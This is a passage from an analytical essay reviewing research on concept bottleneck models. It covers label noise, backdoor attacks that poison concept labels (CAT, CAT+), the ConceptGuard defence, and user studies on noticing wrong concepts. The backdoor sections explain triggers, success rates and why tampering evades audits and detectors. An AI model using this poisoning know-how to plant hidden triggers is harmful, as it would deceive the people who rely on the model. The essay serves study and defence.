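Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels distort training steps less under CPO than under cross-entropy. But the proof relies on all of CPO's steps being smaller, including those for correct labels. Halving every cross-entropy step would also satisfy the theorem without making a model any better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

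The table suggests a better explanation. A wrong label that contradicts the model pushes it almost as strongly under CPO as under cross-entropy (0.81 against 0.9). The difference appears once the model already favours the recorded label. Cross-entropy keeps pushing it towards certainty, which for a wrong label means memorising it, while CPO nearly stops. Suppose a fifth of the labels are wrong for a set of pictures that the network can't tell apart. Cross-entropy settles where the model gives the true value a probability of 0.8, and CPO settles at about 0.67. Both display the right concept, but CPO's model is less sure of it. This fits an example from Penaloza and colleagues, who covered up a bird with white underparts. The cross-entropy model gave "white underparts" a value of 0.01, a confident "no", and the CPO model gave it 0.53.

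In practice, CPO helped more than the theorem can explain. Without added noise, it raised the joint model's species accuracy from 75.3% to 80.0%. When the researchers altered labels within each group of related concepts with 40% probability, accuracy was 68.2% with cross-entropy and 78.0% with CPO. The advantage grew from about five points to ten, so CPO, unlike SAM, seems to counter the noise. CPO also outperformed cross-entropy when the labels that crowdworkers had rated least certain were the most likely to be wrong.

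Part of the gain may come from how joint training balances its two losses. A weaker concept loss gives more influence to the answer loss, which uses correct labels. Cross-entropy might also have kept more of its answer accuracy with a concept weight smaller than the 1, 5 and 10 that Penaloza and colleagues tried.

The displayed concepts recovered much less than the answers did. Under the same 40% group noise, the CPO model's species accuracy dropped by just two points, but its concept AUC fell from 0.952 to 0.695, only slightly above the cross-entropy model's 0.652 (guessing scores 0.5). Someone who judged the training method only by its answers would wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

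### When the errors are deliberate

Monitoring only the answers could miss a lot of tampering. When each group of concepts had a 10% chance of being altered, the joint cross-entropy model of Penaloza and colleagues lost 1.2 points of species accuracy, less than the variation between its training runs. On animals, the independent model of Park and colleagues lost about one point when they flipped one label in ten. Tampering would show up much sooner in the answers of an independent bird model, which is a reason to use that training method apart from its accuracy.

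Rechecking a sample of the labels is a good way to find widespread errors but can easily miss a few deliberate ones. Suppose an auditor rechecks 1% of the 5,994 training photographs of birds, which is 60 photographs and 6,720 concept labels. If 10% of all labels are wrong, the auditor will find about 670 errors. If someone has changed one concept on the 30 photographs of a single species, the sample has about a 26% chance of including any of them. Even then, the auditor would probably see only one wrong label among thousands, and it would look exactly like a crowdworker's mistake.

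Tampering is even harder to recognise where honest errors already follow a pattern. In the knee data, Koh and colleagues filled in "no bone spur" for patients with milder knee disease, so the errors in those labels are all missed spurs. If someone changed a few more of these patients' labels to "no", the changes would not stand out. Tampering with a language model's labels would also be hard to spot, since nobody expects them to match an expert's and few people will ask why a particular one is wrong.

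Park and colleagues and Penaloza and colleagues tested random flips, not labels chosen by an attacker, and their results don't carry over to chosen labels. A concept predictor can tolerate random errors because correct labels on similar knees outnumber them. Suppose 1,000 training knees have a spur on the tibia and 200 of them are wrongly labeled "no". If the 200 are scattered at random, every kind of knee still has about four right labels for each wrong one, and the predictor can learn what a spur looks like. If the 200 are all the knees with small spurs, the predictor sees only wrong labels for small spurs and learns to treat them as absent.

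The overall error rate is 20% in both cases, but in the second case, the tibia value of the toy knee with values of (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) could drop to zero if its spur is small. Its score would then fall from 3.7 to 2.1, and the model would no longer call it severe. Training methods that tolerate noise offer little help. CPO and cross-entropy both learn the wrong value when every label in a group is wrong. SAM discourages finely tuned exceptions, but "small spurs don't count" is a simple rule.

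An attacker can also choose which concepts to corrupt. Random flips mostly hit concepts that hardly affect the answer, while an attacker who knows the weights can target the few that decide it. Park and colleagues found that noise also damaged these concepts most. Small spurs are a group that already exists in the data, but an attacker who can edit the labels can tie wrong labels to a pattern of their own choosing, which is how a backdoor works.

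## Can tampered training labels hide a trigger in the model?

Tampered training labels can hide a trigger in a CBM, at least when researchers activate it by setting the concept values directly rather than by showing the model a picture. In the main demonstration, a planted pattern of concepts made the model assign 93% of bird photographs to a species the attackers had chosen, yet the model still correctly named about three quarters of the birds when the pattern was absent. The species in the main results was one of the easiest to attack.

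### A pattern of concepts as the trigger

In *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, a revision of their *CAT* paper, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024) plant a trigger in the training labels. The trigger is a set of concepts with a value for each, chosen by the attacker. In a small share of the training records, the attacker overwrites those concept labels with the trigger values and changes the answer label to a target class, leaving the photographs unchanged. A class predictor trained on this mixture learns the ordinary link between concepts and answers, but also learns to answer with the target class when the trigger appears.

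Suppose the toy knee model has two more concepts that have no bearing on severity, a metal screw (d) and a film marker (e). An attacker wants every knee with both to come out as not severe. After training on the tampered labels, the class predictor might compute

score = 2a + 2b + 3c − 6 × max(0, d + e − 1)

The last term is zero unless the screw and the marker are both present. A knee with two spurs and a narrowed joint space scores 7 with or without a screw. With both a screw and a marker, it scores 1, and the model no longer answers "severe". If hardly any test knees have both, ordinary testing won't reveal the rule.

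A linear class predictor can't react to a combination in this way, because each concept adds or subtracts a fixed amount. It can still hide a long trigger. Twenty irrelevant concepts weighted −0.3 each subtract 6 points together, but any one of them subtracts only 0.3. Lai and colleagues used a class predictor with a hidden layer, which can learn either kind of rule, and long triggers of 20 out of 116 concepts for birds and 17 out of 85 for animals.

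The attack has two forms. CAT builds its trigger from the concepts that matter least for the target class, since people tend to overlook them and models give them little weight. CAT+ chooses the concept values most strongly associated with the target class.

### What CAT and CAT+ achieved

Lai and colleagues trained joint CBMs on CUB and AwA with 2%, 5% or 10% of the training records poisoned. They counted an attack as successful when the model assigned the target class to a test photograph of another class after they added the trigger. Without poisoning, the models correctly classified 80.70% of the birds in CUB and 84.68% of the animals in AwA.

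| Data | Records poisoned | Success, CAT | Success, CAT+ | Accuracy without the trigger, CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 2% | 24.36% | 77.65% | 80.26% |
| Birds (CUB) | 5% | 35.90% | 87.51% | 78.82% |
| Birds (CUB) | 10% | 59.28% | 93.01% | 75.53% |
| Animals (AwA) | 2% | 31.43% | 25.32% | 82.87% |
| Animals (AwA) | 5% | 50.03% | 45.37% | 80.62% |
| Animals (AwA) | 10% | 64.80% | 65.32% | 76.99% |

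The first row is the most worrying. With only 2% of the bird records poisoned, CAT+ succeeded more than three times in four, and the model's accuracy on ordinary birds fell by less than half a percentage point, too little for anyone to notice. With 10% poisoned, accuracy fell by five points on birds and almost eight on animals, and a developer who had trained a clean version would probably question a drop that large. On animals, CAT+ was no better than CAT.

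The bird rows describe a single target species, the first in the dataset's list. Lai and colleagues also repeated the attack with 50 different target species at 10% poisoning. On average, CAT succeeded 31% of the time and CAT+ 34%. CAT+ beat CAT for 26 species and lost for 24, about what chance would produce. CAT+ succeeded less than 10% of the time for 13 species and more than 90% for only two, one of which is the species in the main results. So 93% is close to the best case, and an attacker who needed one particular species might well fail.

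The length of the trigger also matters, but longer triggers don't always work better. With 10% of the bird records poisoned, a CAT+ trigger worked 27% of the time with two concepts, 64% with 12, 39% with 15 and 93% with 20. Short triggers did better on some other data. On fruit photographs, a trigger using eight of the 58 concepts worked 95% of the time with 2% of the records poisoned.

Lai and colleagues give no success rate for the CAT+ trigger in an unpoisoned model. The trigger consists of values typical of the target species, so writing 20 of them into a clean model's concepts should already push some birds towards that species. Poisoning clearly increases the success rate, which rises on birds from 58% with 1% of records poisoned to 93% with 10%, but we don't know how much of the 58% would occur without it.

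### Can a photograph fire it?

All the success rates so far come from a test that a real attacker could not carry out. Lai and colleagues ran each test photograph through the concept predictor, overwrote the trigger concepts in the output and passed the result to the class predictor. They note that an attacker normally controls only the image. They leave as an open problem how to write a program that alters a photograph so that it looks similar but makes the concept predictor output the trigger.

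Lai and colleagues' appendix describes a first attempt to produce the trigger by altering photographs, using CAT on birds with 10% of the records poisoned. Their program produced the trigger for 72% of photographs, and the attack succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 59% when the researchers wrote the trigger in by hand. If the attack needed the complete trigger, the expected success rate would be about 43% (72% of 59%), so part of the trigger may often be enough. The researchers concede that the altered pictures don't yet resemble the originals closely enough, and they call the program a preliminary demonstration.

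Even a good version of this program would leave it unclear what an attacker gains from the backdoor. Building it requires access to the concept predictor, and someone with that access can change the answer with an ordinary adversarial perturbation, as Rasheed and colleagues did, without tampering with the training data. A user who can correct concepts could type in the trigger, but could just as easily type in the target species' concepts.

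A backdoor would be more useful to an attacker if the trigger occurred in unaltered pictures. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary object in the scene as the trigger in models that caption images or answer questions about them. CAT's long triggers can't work that way because no real bird has 20 unrelated features at once. In the knee example, though, a screw and a film marker could easily appear together.

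### Would anyone notice?

Lai and colleagues claim that the attack is stealthy, because a few changed values are hard to notice among a hundred concepts and the labels already contain many honest mistakes. But in *Birds look like cars*, Hubert Baniecki and Przemyslaw Biecek argue that backdoors should be much easier to find in a CBM than in other interpretable networks, because a person can compare each named concept with the picture.

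The backdoors were planted only in prototype networks that classify skin lesions and bone X-rays, with a small mark in a corner of the image as the trigger. In one version, the network was also trained to keep its explanation nearly the same when the mark was present. The mark changed the diagnosis for 75% to 91% of images, depending on the network and data, and the explanation usually did not point to the mark. In another version, the network displayed misleading evidence for the wrong diagnosis, and the attack worked on 78% to 97% of images.

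Baniecki and Biecek did not test the comparison with CBMs. They wrote that no work on backdoors in CBMs existed, though *CAT* had appeared the year before. Part of their argument still holds for a CBM whose class predictor receives only the displayed, rounded concepts, because a backdoor in such a model can't change the predicted class without changing the displayed concepts.

CAT's trigger consists of concept values, so it appears in the display. For birds, where most concepts are absent, CAT marks every trigger concept as present, so a user would see up to 20 features that the bird doesn't have.

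Lai and colleagues tested their claim on three computer vision experts. Each expert received 60 bird records, 30 clean and 30 poisoned, and had to pick out the poisoned ones. The published measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accusations that were right) and recall (the share of poisoned records caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The published precision and recall are enough to work out how many records each expert accused.

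| Judge | Records called poisoned | Of these, really poisoned | Right answers out of 60 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 59 | 30 | 31 | 0.674 |
| Expert 2 | 17 | 8 | 29 | 0.340 |
| Expert 3 | 3 | 1 | 29 | 0.061 |
| Someone who accuses every record | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0.667 |

The best score is unimpressive compared with the last row, where calling every record poisoned gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 1 / 1.5 = 0.667. Expert 1 called almost every record poisoned, and all three experts were right about half the time. GPT-4 Vision, a language model that can read images, did no better. In each of three runs, it called all 30 clean records poisoned and missed between one and four of the poisoned ones.

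As evidence about people reading lists of concepts, this supports Lai and colleagues, although three judges are very few. It is weak evidence about Baniecki and Biecek's view, because the experts were told to avoid relying on the photographs and species labels, and comparing the concepts with the picture is what is supposed to reveal the backdoor. Expert 1 reported looking at the relation between concepts and images anyway, so the experts may not have followed this instruction. The experts also weren't birders. One complained that many of the honest labels were wrong and compared the task to "pouring Coca-Cola into Pepsi".

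The bird labels contained unintentional mistakes partly because Lai and colleagues chose to skip the majority vote that Koh and colleagues had used to clean them. Photographs of the same species therefore kept different concept lists. If Lai and colleagues had taken the vote before poisoning the data, every clean record of a species would have had the same list, and the poisoned records would have stood out.

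The attack is fairly easy to find with the information withheld from the experts. Poisoning 2% of the bird records moves 120 photographs into the target species, which then has about 150 instead of 30. Counting the photographs per species would show that one has five times as many as the rest, and four out of five photographs in its folder would show the wrong bird. At 10%, the target species would have about 630 photographs. On AwA, where every photograph of an animal has the same attributes, a short program could flag each record whose attributes differ from those listed for its animal.

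These checks work because the attacker changes the answer labels as well as the concept labels. Lai and colleagues also define a variant that alters only records already in the target class, which would pass the counting test, but they focus on attacks that change both kinds of label. Judging records one at a time won't reveal either attack, because a trigger is a repeated pattern that shows up only when many records are compared, preferably by a program.

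Existing detection software may miss that pattern. Lai and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse, which looks for the smallest image patch that would make the model assign every picture to a given class. A backdoored class needs an unusually small patch. Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged two bird species and missed the real target, which is understandable because it searched for a patch in the pixels and the trigger was in the concepts. Running the same kind of search over concept values would be a fairer test of whether CAT can be detected.

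### Outvoting the trigger

*Guarding the Gate*, from an overlapping team led by Lai, proposes a defence called ConceptGuard that doesn't need to find the trigger. It groups concepts with similar names, so wing colours, for example, may end up together. It then trains a separate CBM on each group and combines their answers by vote. A trigger concept is in only one group, so the other groups' models don't use it.

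The guarantee is simple to derive. Suppose nine groups vote, seven for "severe" and two for "moderate". In the worst case, an attacker who corrupts a group moves its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. With one corrupted group the vote is 6 to 3, and with two it is 5 to 4, so the answer survives. With three it is 4 to 5, and the answer changes. A trigger of k concepts can reach at most k groups, so the answer is safe if

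k ≤ (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

The certified size is the largest k that satisfies this condition, which is 2 for the 7 to 2 vote. Ties go to whichever class comes first in the list, which can lower the limit slightly.

The gap can't be larger than the number of groups, so the certified size can't exceed half that number. Lai's team used four groups for birds and six for animals in their main tests, so the certified sizes were at most 2 and 3, while the triggers they defended against had 20 and 17 concepts. A guarantee against 20 concepts would need at least 40 groups in complete agreement, with fewer than three of the 116 concepts in each group on average. The team defines certified accuracy as the share of test images that the model gets right and the guarantee covers, but reports no values for it.

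The proof also wrongly assumes that a group without trigger concepts learns from clean data. The attacker has changed the answer labels too, and every group's model trains on those. With 5% of the records poisoned by CAT, all four bird models lost between 4 and 5.5 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs. The changed labels could have caused this loss, although some or all of the models probably held trigger concepts as well. Splitting the photographs among the models would limit each altered record to one model, but 120 altered records could still reach every model.

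ConceptGuard nevertheless did well in many of the tests. On birds, with 5% of records poisoned and four groups, it cut CAT+'s success rate from 90% to 17% and CAT's from 45% to 12%. Accuracy on ordinary birds barely changed. The defense probably works because the grouping cuts the trigger into short pieces, and the earlier experiments showed that short triggers are weak. With 10% poisoned, CAT+ still succeeded 34% of the time.

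The table shows how the success rate, with 5% of records poisoned, depends on the number of groups.

| Groups | CAT on animals | CAT+ on animals | CAT+ on birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 48% | 64% | 90% |
| 3 | 29% | 58% | 43% |
| 4 | 49% | 5% | 17% |
| 5 | 11% | 68% | 17% |
| 6 | 14% | 9% | 20% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 19% |

On animals, splitting the concepts into four groups stops CAT+ but does nothing against CAT, while five groups stop CAT but do nothing against CAT+. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't choose between them. Using ten groups takes ten times as much training and isn't always safer. On birds with 10% of the training data poisoned, CAT+ succeeded 44% of the time against ten groups, more often than against four. The test doesn't include an attacker who knows how the defender will group the concepts, though the grouping is easy to guess when it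 depends on the concepts' names.

A further comparison, across 13 target species, is supposed to show models with 5% of records poisoned, with and without the defence. It should be set aside because its figures for the undefended models match, to the second decimal, those that Lai and colleagues published for 10% poisoning, and some are listed under the wrong species. For target species 24, for example, it gives CAT's undefended success rate as 35.48%, which is the earlier figure for species 28, while the earlier figure for species 24 was 0.52%.

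### What the vote does to the explanation

Lai's team writes that ConceptGuard preserves the interpretability of CBMs, but they don't measure it. The user still sees every concept, and a vote of 7 to 2 is easy to understand, but the reasons behind it differ from those in the original model. If each of the three signs in the toy knee example gets its own model, which votes "severe" when its sign is present, the majority agrees with the original weighted sum for seven of the eight combinations. The exception is a knee with a narrowed joint space and no spurs, which scores 3 and counts as severe in the original but loses the vote 1 to 2. Each model receives only one sign, so none can learn that narrowing matters more than a spur.

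Voting also weakens the user's corrections. In a 7 to 2 vote, correcting one concept changes at most one vote, and correcting concepts in two groups can't change the answer. A radiologist's correction affects the vote in the same way as an attacker's tampering, so increasing the certified size makes the model harder to correct.

A more serious problem is that the separate models may owe their accuracy to leakage. On clean data, each of the four bird models correctly identified between 78% and 81% of birds from its own share of the concepts, about 29 if the groups are equal. A single model with all 116 concepts reached 82%. Espinosa Zarlenga's independent CBM reached 48% with 22 concepts. Seven more concepts are unlikely to explain a difference of 30 points. Lai's team trained the group models jointly, so leakage is a more likely explanation. If so, the defence keeps its accuracy through the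 same weakness that makes displayed concepts misleading.

### Tampering with what a concept means

CAT works by altering concept labels, but some CBMs have none because they compute each concept's direction from example pictures. Baniecki and Biecek identify the creation of concepts and labels as a likely point of attack in newer CBMs. Davis Brown and Henry Kvinge had already attacked example pictures in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, but they targeted tools that explain an ordinary network after training, not a CBM.

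In the 2023 conference version of Brown and Kvinge's work, the attacker changes each pixel of a concept's example pictures by at most 8 brightness steps out of 255, so that the network represents them as something else. Pictures of stripes still look like stripes to a person, but the direction computed from them no longer stands for stripes. After the attack, the measured importance of "scaly" for recognising snakes was much lower. In a targeted version, they pushed the network's representation of corgi pictures towards a honeycomb texture, and corgis then appeared important for recognising honeycombs.

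Changes computed for one network also hid the importance of stripes for zebras in two networks of different designs, at all but one of the layers tested, so the attacker did not need the exact network. The same altered pictures misled two explanation tools, so the attacker did not need to know which one the victim used. Brown and Kvinge also found that random noise disturbed the tools. In one test, they measured how far generated pictures of a concept drifted from the originals. The difference was 0.26 between two clean runs, about 1.4 with the attack, and about 1.2 with noise alone. Much of the damage therefore comes from how fragile these concept directions are, and a badly compressed set of example pictures might cause some of it by accident.

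In a CBM, an altered concept direction would affect every image without a trigger. Inspecting the source images would not reveal the change, because the folder named "stripes" does contain images of stripes. The error would appear in use, when the model's display lists stripes for an animal that has none, and someone would have to look at the animal to catch it.

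## Do people notice when the displayed concepts are wrong?

People notice some wrong concepts but leave most uncorrected. Bogani and colleagues let users change any entry in a list of six concepts with one click. Users changed a wrong entry 33% of the time when the list described a bird and 22% when it described an email. These errors were accidental, and neither this study nor the three others discussed below showed people concepts that an attacker had altered. How often people would notice a false concept chosen to seem plausible is therefore unknown.

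Users can trust a model too much and accept a false answer or a false reason, or trust it too little and reject a correct answer. Suppose the toy knee model correctly grades a knee as severe but lists a spur on the tibia that isn't there. One doctor believes the list and treats the spur. Another sees on the X-ray that there is no spur, concludes from this error that the model is unreliable, and ignores the correct grade.

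### Ten emails or ten sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran two experiments with 705 native English speakers from the UK, recruited online. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people judged whether each photograph showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Each person classified ten items without learning whether their answers were right. The CBM for each task had six concepts, three pointing to each answer. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", and the bird concepts included "white throat" and "striped chest".

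Some participants worked alone, and some saw only the model's answer. Others saw the answer with the six concepts, and the rest could also switch a concept on or off to see whether the answer changed. The researchers picked the items so that the model was right on eight out of ten, which means someone who always copied the model would score 80%.

| Support | Emails, all | Birds, all | Birds the model got right | Birds the model got wrong |
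|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Answer and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The approximate figures in the last column are calculated from the other two bird columns. People who saw only the model's answer scored 79% on all ten birds and 85% on the eight that the model got right, so they scored about (79 − 0.8 × 85) / 0.2 = 55% on the two it got wrong. Rounding could shift these estimates by four or five points.

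On emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than alone, and the three kinds helped about equally. But when the model was wrong, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, while people who also saw the concepts were right 68% of the time. Seeing the reasons helped people reject bad answers, which is what a CBM is supposed to do.

However, the evidence for this benefit is weak. Each person saw only two such emails, so each percentage comes from fewer than 200 answers about the same six emails, and the difference was barely statistically significant. People who saw the concepts did about as well on these emails as people with no AI, so the list seems to have undone the harm of a misleading answer without improving on people's own judgement. The group that could also change the concepts did not do significantly better than the answer-only group, which is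 odd if seeing the concepts caused the benefit.

The benefit didn't recur with the sparrows. On birds that the model got right, showing the concepts raised people's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but the difference was not significant. On birds that it got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right about half the time, no better than people who saw only the model's answer and apparently worse than people working alone. Useful concepts should make people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. These may only have made the model's answer more convincing.

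One possible explanation is that most people already know roughly what a fraudulent email looks like, so they can tell when a reason doesn't fit. Few people know what a Le Conte's sparrow looks like, and participants had only three example photographs of each species to learn from. If so, displaying concepts protects people mainly on tasks they already understand, where they need protection least. Bogani and colleagues view concepts more favourably for unfamiliar tasks, because only the groups that saw concepts had significantly better overall accuracy on sparrows than unaided accuracy. Both readings fit the data, since a persuasive display raises overall accuracy when the model is right 80% of the time.

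The unaided sparrow group may also have been unusually attentive. Bogani and colleagues excluded 196 people for failing attention checks, and 130 of them were in that group, possibly because people without AI support were not used to reading text on the screen. These uneven exclusions make the group's score hard to compare with the others. The researchers also stopped assigning people at random after the first 400 to fill the groups that had lost people, though they report the same results using only those 400.

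### Which entries did people change?

The group that could change the concepts gives the most direct evidence on whether people notice errors, because each click shows which entry the user questioned. Conditions were very favourable for noticing errors. The list had only six entries, and Bogani and colleagues chose bird photographs in which every relevant body part was visible. They also asked participants to adjust the list to match their own assessment even when they agreed with the answer.

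| | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who never changed a concept | 36% | 35% |
| Wrong entries that users changed | 22% | 33% |
| Right entries that users changed | 9% | 5% |
| Accuracy on items where they changed something | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy on items where they changed nothing | 83% | 79% |

Users changed wrong entries more often than right ones, but most entries are right, so many of the changes were still to right entries. In a list about a bird with one wrong entry and five right ones, the average user would change 0.33 wrong entries and 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 right ones. In the same kind of list about an email, the average user would change 0.22 wrong entries and 5 × 0.09 = 0.45 right ones, so about two in three changes would make the list worse.

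Clicks are an imperfect measure of whether people noticed errors. Some people may have seen an error and left it uncorrected, especially if they were already sure of their answer. Others may have changed a correct entry to see what would happen, which the instructions encouraged. The 65% of bird participants who clicked at least once corrected about half of the wrong entries.

Another weakness of the email figures is that language models produced the concept labels treated as correct. When two of the researchers labelled the study's emails, they agreed on only 74% of the entries, compared with 90% for the birds. If two careful people disagree about whether an email has an "operational tone", a user who leaves that entry unchanged has not clearly missed an error. Such a concept would also be useful to an attacker, because it would be hard to prove false.

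In the bird task, people who changed at least one concept during the experiment were right 86% of the time, significantly more than the 79% of people who saw only the model's answer. They also caught more of the model's mistakes, answering correctly on 65% of the birds it got wrong. But these people chose to change concepts, so they may have been more careful to begin with. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, because leaving out the people who never changed a concept did not improve results as much on emails. Their tables weaken this argument, because the email gain was smaller but not negligible. Leaving those people out raised the odds of a right answer, relative to working alone, from 1.65 to 2.04 times on emails and from 1.98 to 2.69 times on birds.

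Bogani and colleagues' instructions to users show how difficult it is to display a CBM honestly. The researchers warned users that the same list of concepts could lead to different answers, because the answer also depends on how strongly the model detects each one. This is true of any CBM with soft concepts, and users should know it. But the warning also lets them explain away any list that doesn't fit the model's answer, even when the mismatch comes from tampering.

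### When a wrong reason spoils a right answer

Sinha and colleagues designed their attack to falsify the displayed concepts without changing the model's answer. The likely harm is that people believe the false concepts, but Bogani and colleagues also found signs that wrong concepts lead people to doubt a correct model. For the sparrows that the model identified correctly, each list of concepts had between zero and two wrong entries. Among people who could see the concepts but not change them, each additional wrong entry multiplied the odds that they answered correctly by 0.72.

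If users accept a correct answer 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1) when all the listed concepts are right, they would, by this estimate, accept it about 87% of the time (6.5 to 1) when one is wrong and about 82% of the time (4.7 to 1) when two are. Two wrong concepts would lead about one user in twelve to reject a correct answer that they would otherwise have accepted.

The estimate is very uncertain, since the plausible range for the multiplier, 0.32 to 1.59, includes no effect and even a benefit from errors. The comparison with people who could change the concepts is more reliable because both groups saw photographs from the same set. Wrong entries had no harmful effect on the people who could change them (the multiplier is 1.12 in the text and 1.21 in the table), and the difference between the two groups was significant. Perhaps people who can correct a mistake still use the rest of the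 model's advice, while people who can only look at the mistake lose trust in the whole model. Bogani and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and probably too small to measure the effect well.

People who used the correction feature also agreed slightly less that the model could do better than a human novice. On a seven-point scale, their median agreement was 4 for identifying sparrows and 3.5 for emails, compared with 5 and 4 among people who saw only the model's answer. The model did do better in both experiments, getting 80% of the items right compared with 73% and 76% for unaided participants. Overall trust scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

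An attacker can use false entries that people don't notice to mislead them about the reasons for a model's answer, or obvious ones to make them reject a correct answer. Someone who wants a hospital to stop using a good model might prefer the obvious kind.

### Doctors and card players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested CBMs with twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each classified ten photographs of skin as either melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A CBM with 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", provided a second opinion, which was right on 70% of the photographs. The experts could change each concept's value with a slider, and seven did so at least once.

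When the experts changed no concepts, they agreed with the model about 81% of the time, 11 percentage points above its accuracy, which Furby and colleagues interpret as overtrust. When the experts did change concepts, they agreed with the model's original answer 66% of the time. The researchers conclude that interacting with the concepts brought the experts' trust closer to the model's accuracy.

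This conclusion assumes that the model was equally accurate whether or not the experts changed concepts. But the experts chose when to change them, and they probably did so more often when something looked wrong. They made changes in 32 of the 120 diagnoses. The model was right in 84 diagnoses overall, so if it was right in only half of those 32, it was right in 68 of the other 88, or 77%. The experts' agreement in those 88 cases would then have been only about four points too high, which would be little overtrust.

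Comparing an agreement rate with an accuracy rate is also a poor test of trust. If a model is right on seven cases out of ten, a user who accepts all three wrong answers and rejects three right ones also agrees with it 70% of the time. That user looks perfectly calibrated but gets only four cases right. The experts' own accuracy is a better measure, and it was 78.0% for those who never changed a concept and 78.6% for those who did. The study had no group without AI support, so we can't tell whether the model helped either group.

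Furby and colleagues also report that agreement between the experts and the model rose from 66% to 78% when the experts changed concepts. However, the 78% counts agreement with any answer the model gave along the way. Some of the rise is automatic, because there are only two possible diagnoses, and the model has given both once a change flips its answer.

Their other experiment used the card game blackjack, with 104 people, mostly university staff and students. The concepts described the cards on the table, such as the total value of the player's hand, and the model recommended a move. Half the participants used a model that recommended the best move 98.9% of the time. The others used a faulty one that did so 81.3% of the time. Furby and colleagues had trained the faulty model on cards with a different design for the aces and sevens, so it misread some ordinary cards. Such errors are easy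 to spot, because people can add up the cards themselves.

Players agreed with the good model 80% of the time and with the faulty one 75% of the time, even though the models' accuracy differed by almost 18 points. Some players therefore trusted the faulty model too much, and many trusted the good one too little, since they rejected one in five of its recommendations when it was almost always right. Furby and colleagues suggest that players who follow their own strategy may disagree with the strategy the model learned.

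The players who used the sliders seem to have noticed the misread cards. They made fewer changes over time when the model read the cards correctly, but kept making about two per move when it misread them. With the faulty model and no heat maps, players who changed concepts chose the best move 84% of the time, compared with 76% for players who could have changed them but didn't. That group had only 13 people, and overall, changing concepts did not significantly improve accuracy.

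Across these experiments, a large minority of participants never adjusted the concepts. In the blackjack study, a majority never did, as only 23 of the 52 players with sliders used them. People who don't check the concepts will miss even obvious errors.

### How long a list can a person check?

In the earlier *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied how many concepts people can handle. They gave 125 online participants photographs of scenes such as bedrooms, with a list of objects that might appear in them. Participants marked the objects they could see and then guessed which of four scenes a model would name.

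| Concepts in the list | Present concepts that people recognised | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds |

People spent more time on longer lists but less on each concept, about 2.2 seconds with eight concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32. At 1.4 seconds each, checking all 112 bird concepts would take more than two and a half minutes per photograph. When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64, the longest option.

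The experiments measured whether people could find concepts in a picture, not whether they would catch a mistake in a model's list. But to notice that a concept has been erased from the list, a user also has to see it in the picture. Suppose ten of 32 concepts are present and an attacker erases one. At the recognition rate for 32 concepts, a user who checks every entry has a 57% chance of seeing the erased concept, but will also miss about four of the nine that the list correctly includes. The user then disagrees with the model on four or five concepts, and the model is wrong about at most one of them. This example may exaggerate the confusion, because seeing the model's list might help people spot the concepts it mentions.

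Short lists of concepts are easier to check, but this helps only if the model uses few concepts, like the six-concept models of Bogani and colleagues. If users saw only part of a long list, an attacker could manipulate the hidden concepts.

### Reasons written to persuade

The closest evidence on deliberate deception comes from *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), which tested written explanations from a language model rather than CBMs. Each of 205 participants saw 40 exam-style questions on subjects from medicine to law, each with an answer and an explanation. Ten of the answers were right. The other 30 were wrong, and the language model had written a plausible defence of each. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what it was based on.

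In about 65% of cases, people said they relied mainly on the explanation. In those cases, they gave wrong answers an average trust rating of 4.53 and right answers 4.59, which was not a significant difference. People who relied on their own knowledge were much better at telling the two apart, rating wrong answers 4.47 and right answers 5.76.

The near-equal ratings make people look more gullible than they were. Anyone who spotted a wrong answer because they knew the subject would probably have given their own knowledge as the reason, and so would not be counted among those who relied on the explanation. When Fan and colleagues analysed all the answers together, regardless of reason, ratings were about 0.37 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, still a small gap on a seven-point scale. They also didn't show anyone the wrong answers without an explanation, so it's impossible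 to separate the effect of a persuasive text from the difficulty of the question.

People were most easily misled on difficult questions, where they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, and in biology and medicine, where wrong answers received a trust rating of 5.10 and right answers 4.76. On easy questions, wrong answers received 3.69 and right answers 4.98, and in mathematics and law people trusted wrong answers about a point less than right ones. The explanations that preserved the most trust imitated an expert, using citations or statistics in a neutral tone. Flattery and displays of empathy generally worked less well.

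A list of concepts has no citations or tone, so an attacker has fewer ways to persuade. Each entry is also a specific claim about the picture, and a user can check "striped chest" by looking at the bird. But a list looks neutral and factual by default, which is the style that worked best in the written explanations. Some claims also take expertise to check. A patient looking at their own X-ray can't judge a bone spur any better than most of the participants could judge a difficult medical question.

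### Accidents and chosen falsehoods

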